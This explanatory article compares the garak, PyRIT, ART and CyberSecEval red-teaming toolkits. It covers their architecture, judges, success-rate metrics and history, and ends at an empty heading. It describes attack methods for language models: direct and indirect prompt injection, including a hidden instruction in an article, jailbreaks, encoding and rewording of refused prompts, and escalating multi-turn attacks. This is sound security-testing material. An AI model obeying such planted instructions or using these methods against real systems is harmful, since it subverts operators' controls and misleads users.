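# Garak, PyRIT, ART and CyberSecEval: what the main AI red-teaming toolkits cover and how they compare

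## What do these toolkits test, and what does bundling them mean?

Garak, PyRIT, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and CyberSecEval are free software packages for testing how AI systems hold up under attack. People often mention them together, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) puts PyRIT, garak and CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted tools in the field, but the four are different kinds of tool. Garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Garak is a scanner that runs a stock of tests on a model the user chooses. PyRIT is a framework that gives testers the parts to assemble an attack. CyberSecEval is a benchmark suite, a fixed set of tasks that yields scores for models. ART is a library of classical machine-learning attacks and comes from an older line of work on image classifiers and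 other conventional machine learning.

### Red teaming and the failures it looks for

The term "red teaming" passed from warfare into cybersecurity. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin, Martin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. When Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, it described several ways in which AI changes this exercise. Conventional software usually reacts to the same attack in the same way each time, but a generative model may refuse a request once and comply on the fourth try, so a single attempt proves little. The red team also has to look for unfair or false output as well as security breaches. AI systems also vary widely in design, from plain chat windows to applications that accept images, audio and video.

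Checking for one kind of harm in one interface therefore means trying many approaches many times, and the toolkits automate this work. In an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants, Microsoft's team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of the weeks it would otherwise have expected. The company still considers manual probing necessary for finding blind spots.

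Many of the failures involve instructions. An application's developer usually gives the model instructions, called the system prompt, that the user does not see. In a *direct prompt injection*, user input overrides the system prompt. For example, a supermarket's assistant is told to discuss only recipes, but a customer types a message overriding that restriction and gets a limerick about trains. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the instructions are hidden in content that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool result. For example, a user asks for a summary of a gardening article that contains an invisible line telling any AI reader to finish with the word "marmalade". The summary ends with that word, and the user, who did nothing unusual, may never learn why.

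A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. For example, a model with a rule against swearing might swear after a user asks it to play a rude parrot. Jailbreaks overlap with direct prompt injection. Meta defines prompt injection as malicious instructions in untrusted input that aim to override the model's original task, and many jailbreaks would fit that definition. But MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, lists the two separately.

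*Data leakage* is the disclosure of training data, system prompts, personal data or other users' content, such as a hotel's assistant telling one guest what another ordered. A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement given as fact, such as a library's chatbot recommending a novel that doesn't exist. Hallucinations can occur without an attacker, but they belong in these tests because a false answer can do harm by itself.

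A *retrieval pipeline* is a system design that searches a document store and puts the results into the model's prompt, a method also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, a museum's help desk might look up the museum's opening hours before answering. Any document in the store could contain an indirect injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning, gives official definitions of such terms.

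### Attacker, target and judge

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and a fourth tool, Giskard, side by side and found that all four share the same architecture. An attacker component sends an input to the target, which is the model or application under test. A judge decides whether the target's answer counts as a success for the attacker, and a report collects the verdicts. Attacks are paired with judges because detecting a leaked system prompt requires a different check from detecting an insulting joke. Garak calls its judges detectors, PyRIT calls them scorers, and Brokman and colleagues call them evaluators.

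*Static attacks* use a list of prompts written in advance. They take few resources to run and a tester can repeat them exactly, but a developer can train a model against the list if it is public. In an *adaptive attack*, each new prompt depends on the target's earlier answers. PyRIT supported both from its first release. Its single-turn attacks send a prompt and score the reply, while its multi-turn attacks use the score to compose the next message, continuing until they reach the tester's goal. Microsoft described the single-turn style as faster and the multi-turn style as closer to what a real adversary would do.

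Brokman and colleagues instead distinguish between prompts from a predefined set and prompts that an attacker model writes during the test. This differs from the distinction between static and adaptive attacks, because an attacker model that writes new prompts without using the target's answers is neither static nor adaptive.

Judges differ in a similar way. A *string-matching judge* searches the answer for words or patterns, such as the stock apology that begins many models' refusals. It needs almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it can mistake an answer that apologises and then complies for a refusal. A *model-based judge* is a second language model that classifies the answer, often with the attack prompt and a description of a proper response as context. It handles paraphrase better but needs more compute, and its verdict on the same text may change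 from one run to the next. Both kinds make mistakes often enough to alter a result.

In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the judge also determines whether the conversation continues, so a wrong verdict changes the attack as well as the score. A false "success" ends the conversation early, and a false "failure" prolongs one that has already reached its goal.

The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, which Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* documentation defines as the percentage of successful attacks over the total number of attacks:

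attack success rate = successes ÷ attempts

If the judge counts 30 successes in 200 attempts, the success rate is 15%. The numerator includes any attempts the judge wrongly counted as successes, and the denominator depends on what counts as an attempt. Garak by default collects five outputs for each prompt, so 100 prompts produce 500 outputs. If 20 of those prompts each draw one bad output, the rate per output is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%, while the share of prompts that worked at least once is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

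### The four toolkits

Leon Derczynski and colleagues developed garak, which has an Apache 2 licence and a copyright notice that starts in 2023. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, now hosts the code. Its *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page compares garak to nmap, a network scanner used by security staff. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which are plugins that each send prompts meant to trigger one kind of failure. By default, garak runs every active probe. The versions that Brokman and colleagues tested in late 2024 relied mainly on static attacks and string matching, but version 0.18.0 also has adaptive probes.

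PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts in Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024, and AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists it under the MIT licence. Microsoft built it for specialists who control the strategy and supply the first prompts, while the software generates more prompts from them and responds to the answers. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1 describes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the original Python framework, which makes PyRIT somewhat more similar to garak.

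ART is the oldest of the four: the paper that introduced it dates from July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. According to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm. IBM's developer site shows an MIT licence for version 1.19, of January 2025. The library deals with four threats:

- evasion, which changes a model's behaviour by modifying its input
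- poisoning, which tampers with the training data
- extraction, which steals a model by querying it
- inference, which attacks the privacy of the training data

A harmless example of evasion is changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it "toaster". Derczynski and colleagues cite ART as the kind of library that red teams had for image systems but not for language models, and they built garak to try to fill that gap.

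Meta published CyberSecEval in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, its collection of AI safety tools, with an MIT licence on the benchmark code. It began as a test of whether models write insecure code. Version 4 also measures whether a model helps with cyberattacks, wrongly refuses harmless security questions, falls for prompt injection and can repair vulnerable software. Much of this tests what a model will or can do when someone asks without trying to subvert it. Higher scores are better on the repair tests, but worse where the score is an attack success rate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* makes a related distinction between evaluation suites, which are used for measurement, and tools for carrying out a red-team operation.

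### Installing tools together and making them work together

"Bundling" toolkits can mean just installing them on the same machine, or it can mean running them against the same target with the same settings, sending the answers to the same judge and writing the results to one report. Public examples of both exist, and the one that includes all four toolkits only installs them together.

BlackIce, from the data company Databricks, is a Docker image containing 14 open-source tools at fixed versions (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025). A Docker image is a ready-made software environment that starts the same way on any machine. The designers were inspired by Kali Linux, which does the same for conventional security testing, and built BlackIce because AI testing tools often need conflicting versions of the same supporting software. Users can run every tool from one command line. Garak and CyberSecEval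 each run in an isolated environment, while PyRIT runs in a shared one. Under the designers' own scheme, ART should share PyRIT's environment, but its older requirements clash with PyRIT's, so it has its own.

Kaplan and colleagues list poor interoperability as a drawback of separate environments, and it persists inside the image for three of the four toolkits. A short script passes the user's arguments to each isolated tool, which then works much as it would alone. The paper describes no common target settings, judge or report. But BlackIce saves a team days of installation, and its fixed versions make a run easier to repeat. In August 2026, *Databricks joins the Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cummiskey, Pere-Perez and colleagues, 2026) still put the number of tools at 14 and reported more than 6,000 downloads.

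Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent integrates only one of the four toolkits, PyRIT, but does so more deeply than a side-by-side installation. The agent is a service within Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (Microsoft, 2025) announced the first public preview on 4 April 2025. PyRIT supplies the attack strategies, which are ways of disguising or escalating a request. Foundry supplies the starting prompts, a model trained to play the adversary, the judges and the scorecard. That November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents, models that take actions through tools, and added a view for comparing results across systems. All results in that view are scored by the same set of judges, which a side-by-side installation doesn't provide. A success rate from Foundry therefore depends partly on Foundry's judges, and someone who ran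 the same strategies in PyRIT with a different scorer could get a different number.

CyberSecEval 4 has also been adapted to another framework. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, adapts eight tasks from Meta's benchmark to Inspect's common runner and logs. The maintainers left out two more because their version of the autonomous-attack test only simulated the results of the model's commands, and their version of the patching test couldn't confirm that a patch worked. The eight tasks still use different scoring methods: a pattern match for refusals, a code analyser for insecure programs, and a grading model for phishing dialogues. The maintainers therefore warn against averaging scores across tasks.

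They also decline to compare their numbers with Meta's, and the details of their April 2026 run support that decision. To save money, they used 183 of the 7,883 samples per model, about 2%, and replaced the default grading model with GPT-4.1. Ten days later they fixed the scoring code for three tasks, including the phishing test. The code had silently recorded a zero when the grading model wrapped its verdict in formatting that the code could not handle, so the fix could change a score even though the target and the test questions stayed the same.

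Other packages reuse a single toolkit as a component. NVIDIA packages garak in a container for NeMo Evaluator, its system for running model evaluations through a standard interface. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a framework built on PyRIT that lets software engineers write safety tests for agents and rerun them whenever the code changes. Because models behave unpredictably, a RAMPART test can require, for example, that an action be safe in at least 80 percent of runs.

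Combining all four at this depth would require one description of the target, one way of counting attempts and one judge. This is conceivable for garak, PyRIT and the prompt-injection tests in CyberSecEval, since they all send and receive text. But CyberSecEval's coding tasks need a program analyser, and ART's attack on an image classifier produces a label rather than a written answer that a language-model judge could assess.

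## How does garak scan a model?

A garak scan sends a target hundreds or thousands of prompts, checks every answer for a particular failure and reports how often each failure occurred. In version 0.18.0, the current release in December 2026, the user starts a scan by naming the target on the command line. Garak selects the probes and detectors to run and connects to the target, then a component called the harness runs the rest of the scan.

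### From the command line to the target

Garak connects to the target model through a *generator*, which is a wrapper around the target. The name refers to generating the target's answers, not attacks. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a generator takes a prompt, returns the output and handles tasks such as authentication and waiting when a service is busy. NVIDIA supplies generators for models on the user's own machine, for commercial model services and for any web endpoint or Python function.

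The same probes can therefore test a bare model or a finished application with its filters and tools. Unless the user or the probe sets a system prompt, garak gives a chat model a one-line placeholder. A scan of a bare model with that placeholder is weak evidence about an application with a two-page system prompt.

The *harness* pairs probes with detectors. The default harness, "probewise", loads each probe in turn and reads the names of suitable detectors from it. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative that runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector, which garak uses when the user specifies detectors. This gives the user more control, but it can also pair a toxicity detector with a probe about invented software packages, where a pass means very little.

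Each probe creates its prompts and sets how many times to send them. It wraps each prompt in an object called an *attempt*, and the generator adds the target's answers to that object. By default, one attempt holds all five outputs for its prompt. In the usual formula for the attack success rate, however, garak counts each output as a separate attempt.

*Buffs* can alter a probe's prompts before they reach the target, for example by putting them into lower case, paraphrasing them, translating them or encoding them. This is useful because a model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another. In *garak*, Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many slightly altered inputs. No buff runs by default. When the user turns one on, garak drops the original prompts unless set to keep them, so a user who wants to know what the rewording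 changed needs results from both the original and altered prompts.

### How detectors check the answers

A detector looks for one kind of failure and gives each output a score between 0 and 1. Every probe has a *primary detector* and may also have *extended detectors*. By default only the primary one runs, which makes the scan faster and less thorough.

The choice of detector can change the verdict. In version 0.10.0 (2024), one probe tried to get a Windows 10 product key from the target by begging. Its primary detector looked for a product key in the answer, while its extended detector checked whether the target had refused. A model that played along but produced no key would pass the first check and fail the second. Both verdicts would be correct because the detectors measure different things. A default scan records only the primary detector's result.

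Many detectors search for keywords. In a harmless example from the 2024 paper, a probe asked GPT-3.5 whether 7253 is a prime number. It is, but the model said it was not and listed 19 and 383 among its divisors. The detector that caught this error is called DontStartNo, which suggests that it checks the first word of the answer. Such a simple check can work if the probe asks only about prime numbers, because "No" is then always wrong, but it would miss an answer that began with "7253 is composite".

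Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and compare keyword detectors to antivirus signatures, which recognise known problems but do not generalise to new ones. Some detectors look things up instead. The one for invented software packages checked whether the names in an answer existed in a public index such as PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but the result depends on when the scan is run. If an attacker registers an invented name, an answer that failed for including it can pass a later scan.

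Garak uses trained classifiers to detect failures with no telltale wording, such as toxicity and misleading claims. These machine-learning models have learned from labelled examples and score the whole text. They can recognise an insult that contains no listed word, but their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a keyword search. Some of the newer probes use a language model as the judge. Garak's developers recommend that the judge be a different model from both the attacker and the target, because one model in several roles may miss successful attacks.

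The maintainers have begun to measure how good the detectors are. In garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they compare the detectors' verdicts with labels from people and language models, then rank the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are real failures) and recall (the share of real failures that the detector flags). They have not yet tested every detector.

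### From scores to reports

An *evaluator* turns the scores into verdicts. The default, called ThresholdEvaluator in garak's *Scan evaluation*, counts any score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, meaning the attack succeeded. For each pair of probe and detector, garak then prints the number of outputs that passed, the total number of outputs, and PASS or FAIL. A single hit results in FAIL, so a model that gives one bad answer in 500 gets the same verdict as one that gives 400.

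The scan leaves three main files, which garak's *Reporting* describes:

- The JSONL report is a text file with one record per line. It holds the prompts, the answers, the detectors' results and a summary for each pair of probe and detector.
- The hit log contains only the attempts that succeeded.
- The HTML summary is a web page that groups results by module or by an attack catalogue, then by probe and by detector.

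A user who analyses the JSONL report directly needs to count carefully. Garak writes each attempt to the file twice, once when the answers arrive and again after the detectors have scored them, and a status number distinguishes the two entries. It also excludes from the total any outputs that a detector could not score.

The hit log for the GPT-3.5 scan in the 2024 paper, at ten outputs per prompt, had 11,426 entries. The HTML page makes a run of that size readable, but its top level depends on the grouping the user picks. By default, each group takes the score of its worst member, so one poorly scoring probe can lower the score of a category in which everything else passed. The developers advise against averaging the scores within a group because averages hide failures.

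Suppose a probe sends 100 prompts at the default setting of five answers per prompt, and the detector marks 25 of the 500 answers as hits. The attack success rate is 5% and the pass rate is 95%. These rates would be the same if five prompts worked every time or if 25 prompts worked once each.

Garak's documentation now includes a measure that separates the two cases. It is called hit@k, and it estimates the chance that a prompt succeeds at least once in k tries. If a prompt received n answers, of which c were hits, then

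hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n contain no hit. For a prompt with one hit in five answers, hit@2 is 1 − 6 ÷ 10, or 40%. Garak averages this over all the prompts, including those with no hits.

| Tries per prompt (k) | 25 hits on 5 prompts | 25 hits on 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|
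| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |

In the first case, five prompts work against the target every time, and repeating the others gains an attacker nothing. A developer can start by studying those five. In the second case, no prompt works reliably, but a quarter of them work for an attacker who keeps trying, and a patch for any one prompt would barely help. With five outputs per prompt, garak reports hit@1 and hit@5 by default. Both are 5% in the first case, while in the second hit@1 is 5% and hit@5 is 25%.

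The 5% rate is also less certain when the hits come from only a few prompts. If there are at least 30 results, garak adds a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means it draws new samples from the results 10,000 times and measures how much the rate varies. If the 500 answers were independent, the interval would run from about 3% to 7%. But when five prompts account for all the hits, the answers to each prompt are near copies of one another, so the evidence is closer to 5 failures in 100 trials, which gives an interval of roughly 1% to 9%.

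Detector errors add to the uncertainty. If 25 of the 500 answers are failures, and the detector catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 4% of good answers, it will find 20 of the 25 and add 19 false alarms from the other 475. The report would then show 39 hits, about half of them mistakes. Garak adjusts its interval for a detector's error rates when it has them, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect.

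### Scores relative to other models

A pass rate of 95% could be good or poor, depending on how hard the probe is. The maintainers run the probes on a set of reference models, which they call a "bag", to give users a point of comparison. According to garak's *Calibration*, they look for recent models in three size ranges, from about one billion parameters to over 100 billion, with no more than two from any provider. They prefer models with open weights because those are easier to test.

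For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates the reference models' mean pass rate and standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. The target's relative score is a Z-score:

Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate) ÷ standard deviation

If the reference models average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a target at 95% scores +1, which counts as clearly better than average. If they average 98% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same target scores −2. The reference models sometimes agree so closely that the standard deviation is nearly zero, so the maintainers set a minimum for it, both to avoid dividing by zero and because a small set of models cannot represent all language models.

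A target can get a good Z-score despite a bad pass rate if most of the reference models do even worse on the same probe. The reference set also favors open-weight models, so a company that scans a closed commercial model is comparing it mainly with open-weight ones.

Garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5. The maintainers set the grade boundaries from experience. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how to reduce a whole scan to one number. For each probe and detector, garak takes the lower of the two grades. It sorts the results into two tiers by the probe's importance, takes the harmonic mean of each tier, and gives the first tier double weight.

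Low grades pull down a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. If the first tier has grades of 5, 5 and 2, its ordinary average is 4.0 but its harmonic mean is 3.3. With a second tier at 4.0, the final score is (2 × 3.3 + 4.0) ÷ 3, or about 3.6. The maintainers provide this score for people who need a single number, but they call relying on it in place of the full report "a security risk". They also limit comparisons to scans run with the same version and settings of garak.

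### Growth from 2023 to 2026

Derczynski developed garak in the spring of 2023 and released it that June. Early versions already included a module that used one model to attack another. It is named "art" in the release notes for version 0.9.0.4, short for auto-red-team, and is unrelated to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Other early releases added checks for malware requests and for answers that leak data through a formatted link. A later release, whose notes Safety CLI reproduces, divided detectors into primary and extended and added the probe for invented software packages.

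At the time of the 2024 paper, garak had nearly 90 probes in 21 modules. Version 0.18.0 has more than twice as many, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, hallucination and several other risks. However, a probe is a unit of software and may not be a new idea. In 2024, about 15 probes hid a prompt in different encodings, from Morse code to hexadecimal, and several others were shortened copies of larger ones.

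The program also expanded beyond single text prompts. The 2024 version could already send images, and NVIDIA (2025) added audio probes in version 0.12.0. AppSec Santa dates version 0.14.0 to February 2026 and attributes the confidence intervals to 0.14.1. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* dates versions 0.15.0, 0.16.0 and 0.17.0 to May, August and September of that year. The current probes include multi-turn attacks and one that garak's developers designed for agents.

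Garak also changed some of its defaults. It now sends each prompt five times, down from ten in December 2024. A prompt that works 10% of the time has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, compared with about 65% in ten. This setting is the first thing to check when comparing an old scan with a recent one.

### The 2024 attack-generation experiment

The 2024 paper includes a small experiment with the attacker module, by then called "atkgen". Derczynski and colleagues wanted an alternative to static attacks, so they built the simplest adaptive attacker they could.

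They started from Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and used a toxicity classifier to find the ones where the chatbot had produced something toxic. From these they took pairs of turns, each a chatbot message and the person's next message, leaving out the toxic replies. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the person's side of such exchanges. The resulting attacker sees only the target's latest answer when it writes the next message, and has no memory of the earlier conversation.

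The attacker held conversations of five turns per side with seven models. The researchers counted an answer as toxic if the classifier scored it above 0.5.

| Target | Toxic answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |

The attacker drew at least one toxic answer from every target, which is notable because it is much weaker than most of them. The order is also plausible, since OPT and GPT-2 are plain text predictors without the safety training of later chatbots. But the sample is small. *garak* reports ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, which would mean 50 or 100 answers, and neither total can yield exactly 2.9%. With about 100 answers, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is only two toxic replies, too few to rank them.

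The same classifier also chose the training conversations and scored the results. If it mistakes some harmless phrase for toxicity, the attacker may have learned to draw out that phrase, which the classifier would then have counted as a success. Derczynski and colleagues describe the classifier's quality as unknown. The experiment also had no control, such as a run of ordinary conversations, to show how often the classifier would have flagged these models anyway.

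The researchers also saw a problem with the attacker's training data. Developers had used the same conversations to make their models safer, so the targets had probably already been trained against many of these attacks. The researchers' remedy was to let garak collect its own successful attempts and retrain the attacker on them. In December 2024, NVIDIA still described the module as a prototype whose only goal was to elicit toxic output. The targets are now long out of date, and the experiment is mainly interesting as an early step towards the multi-turn probes of 2026.

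### What garak is for, and its limits

Derczynski and colleagues designed garak for what they call "exploration and discovery". Red teaming is supposed to find failures that nobody had thought of, whereas a benchmark's makers must already know which failures to look for. A scan can help red teamers by showing which combinations of attack and weakness deserve a closer look, but Derczynski and colleagues considered it pointless to treat the results as a benchmark. Garak has since acquired grades, Z-scores and a single summary number, which fit poorly with that view. This may be why the maintainers attach so many warnings to them.

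What counts as a failure also depends on the target's purpose. Swearing is a fault in a homework helper but may be wanted in a tool for screenwriters. According to Derczynski and colleagues, a model without a policy on what it may do has no failures in this sense, and a hit is only an observation. The scan cannot supply that policy, so someone has to judge which hits matter before using the pass rate to make a decision.

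The garak paper describes other limits. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might fail, so a clean scan shows only that the chosen probes found nothing. Detectors are fragile because answers vary widely, and a new model's failures may be worded in ways that an older detector misses. Measuring a detector precisely may require people to label answers from each new model. In 2024 the probes were only in English. Users can now specify another language and a translation service, but translation can distort a prompt or an answer.

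Garak also works on what the target returns, but much of an application's security depends on other parts of the system. The 2024 paper excludes code execution and poor access controls from its scope, though version 0.18.0 does have probes for attacks on software that receives a model's output. If an assistant's answer contains a command to delete a customer database, a detector can flag the text. Whether the command would run depends on permissions, which a tester has to check with other tools.

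## How does PyRIT run an attack?

A PyRIT user traditionally starts with an *objective*, a description of what the attacker wants the target to do, and then chooses which parts of PyRIT to use to pursue it, whereas a garak user names a target and gets a stock of tests. PyRIT now also has ready-made scenarios with most of these choices already made, and one of them copies a family of tests from garak.

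### The components

Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks because a user can swap one without rebuilding the others:

- A *dataset* holds objectives, prompts, templates or images.
- A *converter* changes the form of a prompt, for example by translating it, putting it into a Word document or laying it over an image as text. Users can stack several converters.
- A *target* receives the prompt.
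- A *scorer* judges the outcome.
- An *attack* combines the other components to carry out one technique from start to finish. Earlier versions called it an orchestrator.
- *Memory* is the database that records the exchange.

In the simplest case, the attack takes a prompt from a dataset, runs it through the converters, sends it to the target and passes the answer to a scorer. Converters do much the same job as garak's buffs. PyRIT stores both the original and converted forms of each prompt, so a tester reading the results later does not have to decode the prompts.

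The target is often a language model, but it can also be a place to store a file, which is how PyRIT handles indirect prompt injection. In the earlier gardening article example, the first target would be the storage account that holds the article, and the second would be the assistant that reads it. Converters and scorers can call models too, so one attack may involve a model that writes the prompt, another that rephrases it, a third that answers it and a fourth that judges the answer.

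According to Microsoft's *Attacks*, the user supplies the objective, any earlier conversation to continue, and settings for the attacker model, converters and scorers. PyRIT checks these inputs and starts the attack only if the setup succeeds. It cleans up afterwards even if an error occurs. The result contains the outcome and the reason for it, the number of turns, the last answer and the last score.

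### A multi-turn attack, step by step

The simplest multi-turn attack in PyRIT is called RedTeamingAttack. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer could talk the supermarket's recipe assistant into writing a limerick about trains. The tester enters that objective, picks an attacker model, sets a maximum number of turns and chooses a scorer that checks whether a reply contains such a limerick. PyRIT then runs a loop:

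1. The attacker model writes a message that pursues the objective.
2. PyRIT applies any converters and sends the message to the assistant.
3. The assistant replies.
4. The scorer decides whether the reply meets the objective.
5. If it does, the attack ends as a success. If it does not and turns remain, the attacker model receives the reply and writes a new message.

If the target writes the limerick on the fourth turn, PyRIT stops and records four turns. If PyRIT reaches the turn limit first, the attack has failed, but this shows only that one attacker model did not succeed within that many turns.

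The default turn limit was five when the attack was still an orchestrator. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, the reference entry written after the renaming, gives ten. A target that first meets the attack's objective on the seventh turn would pass under the old default and fail under the new one. Garak's default number of outputs per prompt has fallen, so a team that compares old and new results from both tools has to correct for opposite changes.

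Multi-turn attacks also need more model calls. When a model does the scoring, each turn takes at least three calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the scorer. A hundred objectives at ten turns each could take 3,000 calls, while a single-turn attack on the same objectives with prompts written in advance would take 200.

The choice of attacker model also affects the result. Many commercial models refuse to write adversarial prompts, so testers spend time looking for one that will, according to *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Microsoft's team has access to models without the usual safety restrictions, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). An outside team whose attacker model is weaker or refuses more often could get a lower success rate against the same target. PyRIT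 can measure this effect with a scenario that runs the same objectives with several attacker models and reports a success rate for each.

Other multi-turn attacks use the same components in different ways. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several lines of attack at once and drops the less promising ones. One scenario selects techniques as it runs. It usually picks the one that has worked best so far, occasionally tries another at random, and by default stops pursuing an objective after three techniques fail.

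### How scorers judge an answer

Microsoft's *Scoring* divides scorers into two general types. A *true/false scorer* answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the target refused or whether the attack met its objective. A *float-scale scorer* returns a number that measures some property of an answer, such as how severe its harmful content is. PyRIT can also classify answers into categories.

The cheapest true/false scorers are string-matching judges, while the model-based ones cost one model call per score.

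Graded scorers use different scales. Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's content filter, rates text from 0 to 7, while a Likert scale runs from 1 to 5. According to Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers*, PyRIT converts them all to a range from 0 to 1 so that scores are "directly comparable". But the converted scores may still differ in meaning, because the original scales may define their levels differently. For example, a linear conversion turns a Likert rating of 3 into 0.5 and a filter rating of 4 into 0.57, but the second answer isn't necessarily worse.

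An attack needs a yes or no to know when to stop, so the user turns a graded score into a true/false one by setting a threshold. Suppose a scorer rates 100 answers on the five-point scale:

| Rating | Converted score | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |

The attack success rate is 35% if a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, and 20% if the threshold is 0.75. A report should therefore give the threshold along with the rate.

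Users can also combine scorers. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast episode recorded in August 2025, members of Microsoft's red team described requiring both that the target did not refuse and that a judge found violent content. Checking for refusal alone is not enough, because an assistant can change the subject without refusing or doing what the attacker wanted. A person can edit a prompt before PyRIT sends it or decide the score. Microsoft checks scorers against answers that people have labelled.

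### What memory makes possible

PyRIT's database stores prompts, answers, scores, datasets and the results of attacks and scenarios. It can also store embeddings, numerical representations of text that let a tester search for messages with similar meanings. The user can keep the data in a local SQLite file or in Azure SQL, a cloud database that a team can share. A third option is to keep everything in memory, in which case the data disappears when the program ends. Most of the example notebooks use this option by default, so anyone who copies one has to change the setting to keep the results.

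With a persistent database, a tester can filter results by label, export conversations and resume an interrupted scenario. The tester can also copy a conversation without its last turn and try a different message from that point.

Testers who suspect that their scorer was too lenient can run a stricter one over the stored answers without contacting the target. Any difference in the success rate then comes from the scoring. This works well for single-turn attacks, but if the original scorer stopped a multi-turn attack too early, rescoring cannot supply the missing turns.

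The database also collects harmful text and anything the target leaked, so it needs the same protection as other sensitive data.

### From internal scripts to version 1.2.1

In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for attacking conventional machine-learning systems. It did not meet the team's needs for generative AI, and scripts the team began writing in 2022 grew into PyRIT. The first public version, in February 2024, handled only text unless the user did further work. It connected to models on Azure and Hugging Face, and its demonstrations included an automated attack on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot.

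Munoz and Minnich (2024) presented PyRIT that October at a conference on machine learning for information security. They described it as a framework that works with any model or platform, and argued that few open-source tools had grown out of practical red teaming. Their paper includes a proof-of-concept experiment and a case study from real use.

Microsoft released PyRIT 1.0 on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1 on 4 September. Version 1.0 renamed several concepts (attack strategies became techniques, for example), removed support for older code, and changed how memory stores conversations. Teams have to migrate any scripts and saved results from earlier versions.

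As of December 2026, the current version of PyRIT was 1.2.1. PyRIT connects to models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. It can also operate a web application through a browser as a customer would, so a team can test the finished product, including any filters around the model. CoPyRIT, the graphical interface, is for testing by hand. The user sends messages to the target in a browser, records findings and shares them with colleagues.

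The command-line scanner has changed PyRIT's character more. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* calls it "the primary way to run security assessments", which is a long way from the toolkit of 2024, when a specialist assembled each attack. One command, pyrit_scan, runs a whole test automatically, and another, pyrit_shell, lets the user work interactively. The scanner runs *scenarios*, each of which packages techniques, datasets and scoring. Microsoft's *Scenarios*, from shortly before version 1.0, lists ten:

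| Scenario | What it tests | Techniques | Default datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adaptive | Harmful content, with techniques chosen during the run | 10 | 7 |
| Rapid response | Harmful content in several categories | 10 | 7 |
| Jailbreak | Known jailbreak templates | 4 | 1 |
| Leakage | Disclosure of training, personal or confidential data | 12 | 1 |
| Cyber | Willingness to write malware | 1 | 1 |
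| Scam | Willingness to write fraudulent messages | 3 | 1 |
| Psychosocial | Treatment of users in distress | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial benchmark | Success rates of different attacker models | 9 | 1 |
| Red team agent | Attacks for Microsoft's Foundry service | 25 | 1 |
| Encoding | Response to encoded text | 17 | 2 |

Most scenarios also run a baseline, which sends each objective to the target unchanged, so the tester can see whether a technique achieved anything a plain request would not have.

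By default, most PyRIT scenarios take at most four objectives from each dataset, so a default jailbreak scan covers only four. If a technique is tried once on each objective and succeeds once, its success rate is 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 81%. Such a scan is useful for checking that the setup works or for finding a target with almost no defences. It cannot show whether one version of a model is safer than the next unless the user raises the limit.

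### Tests shared with garak

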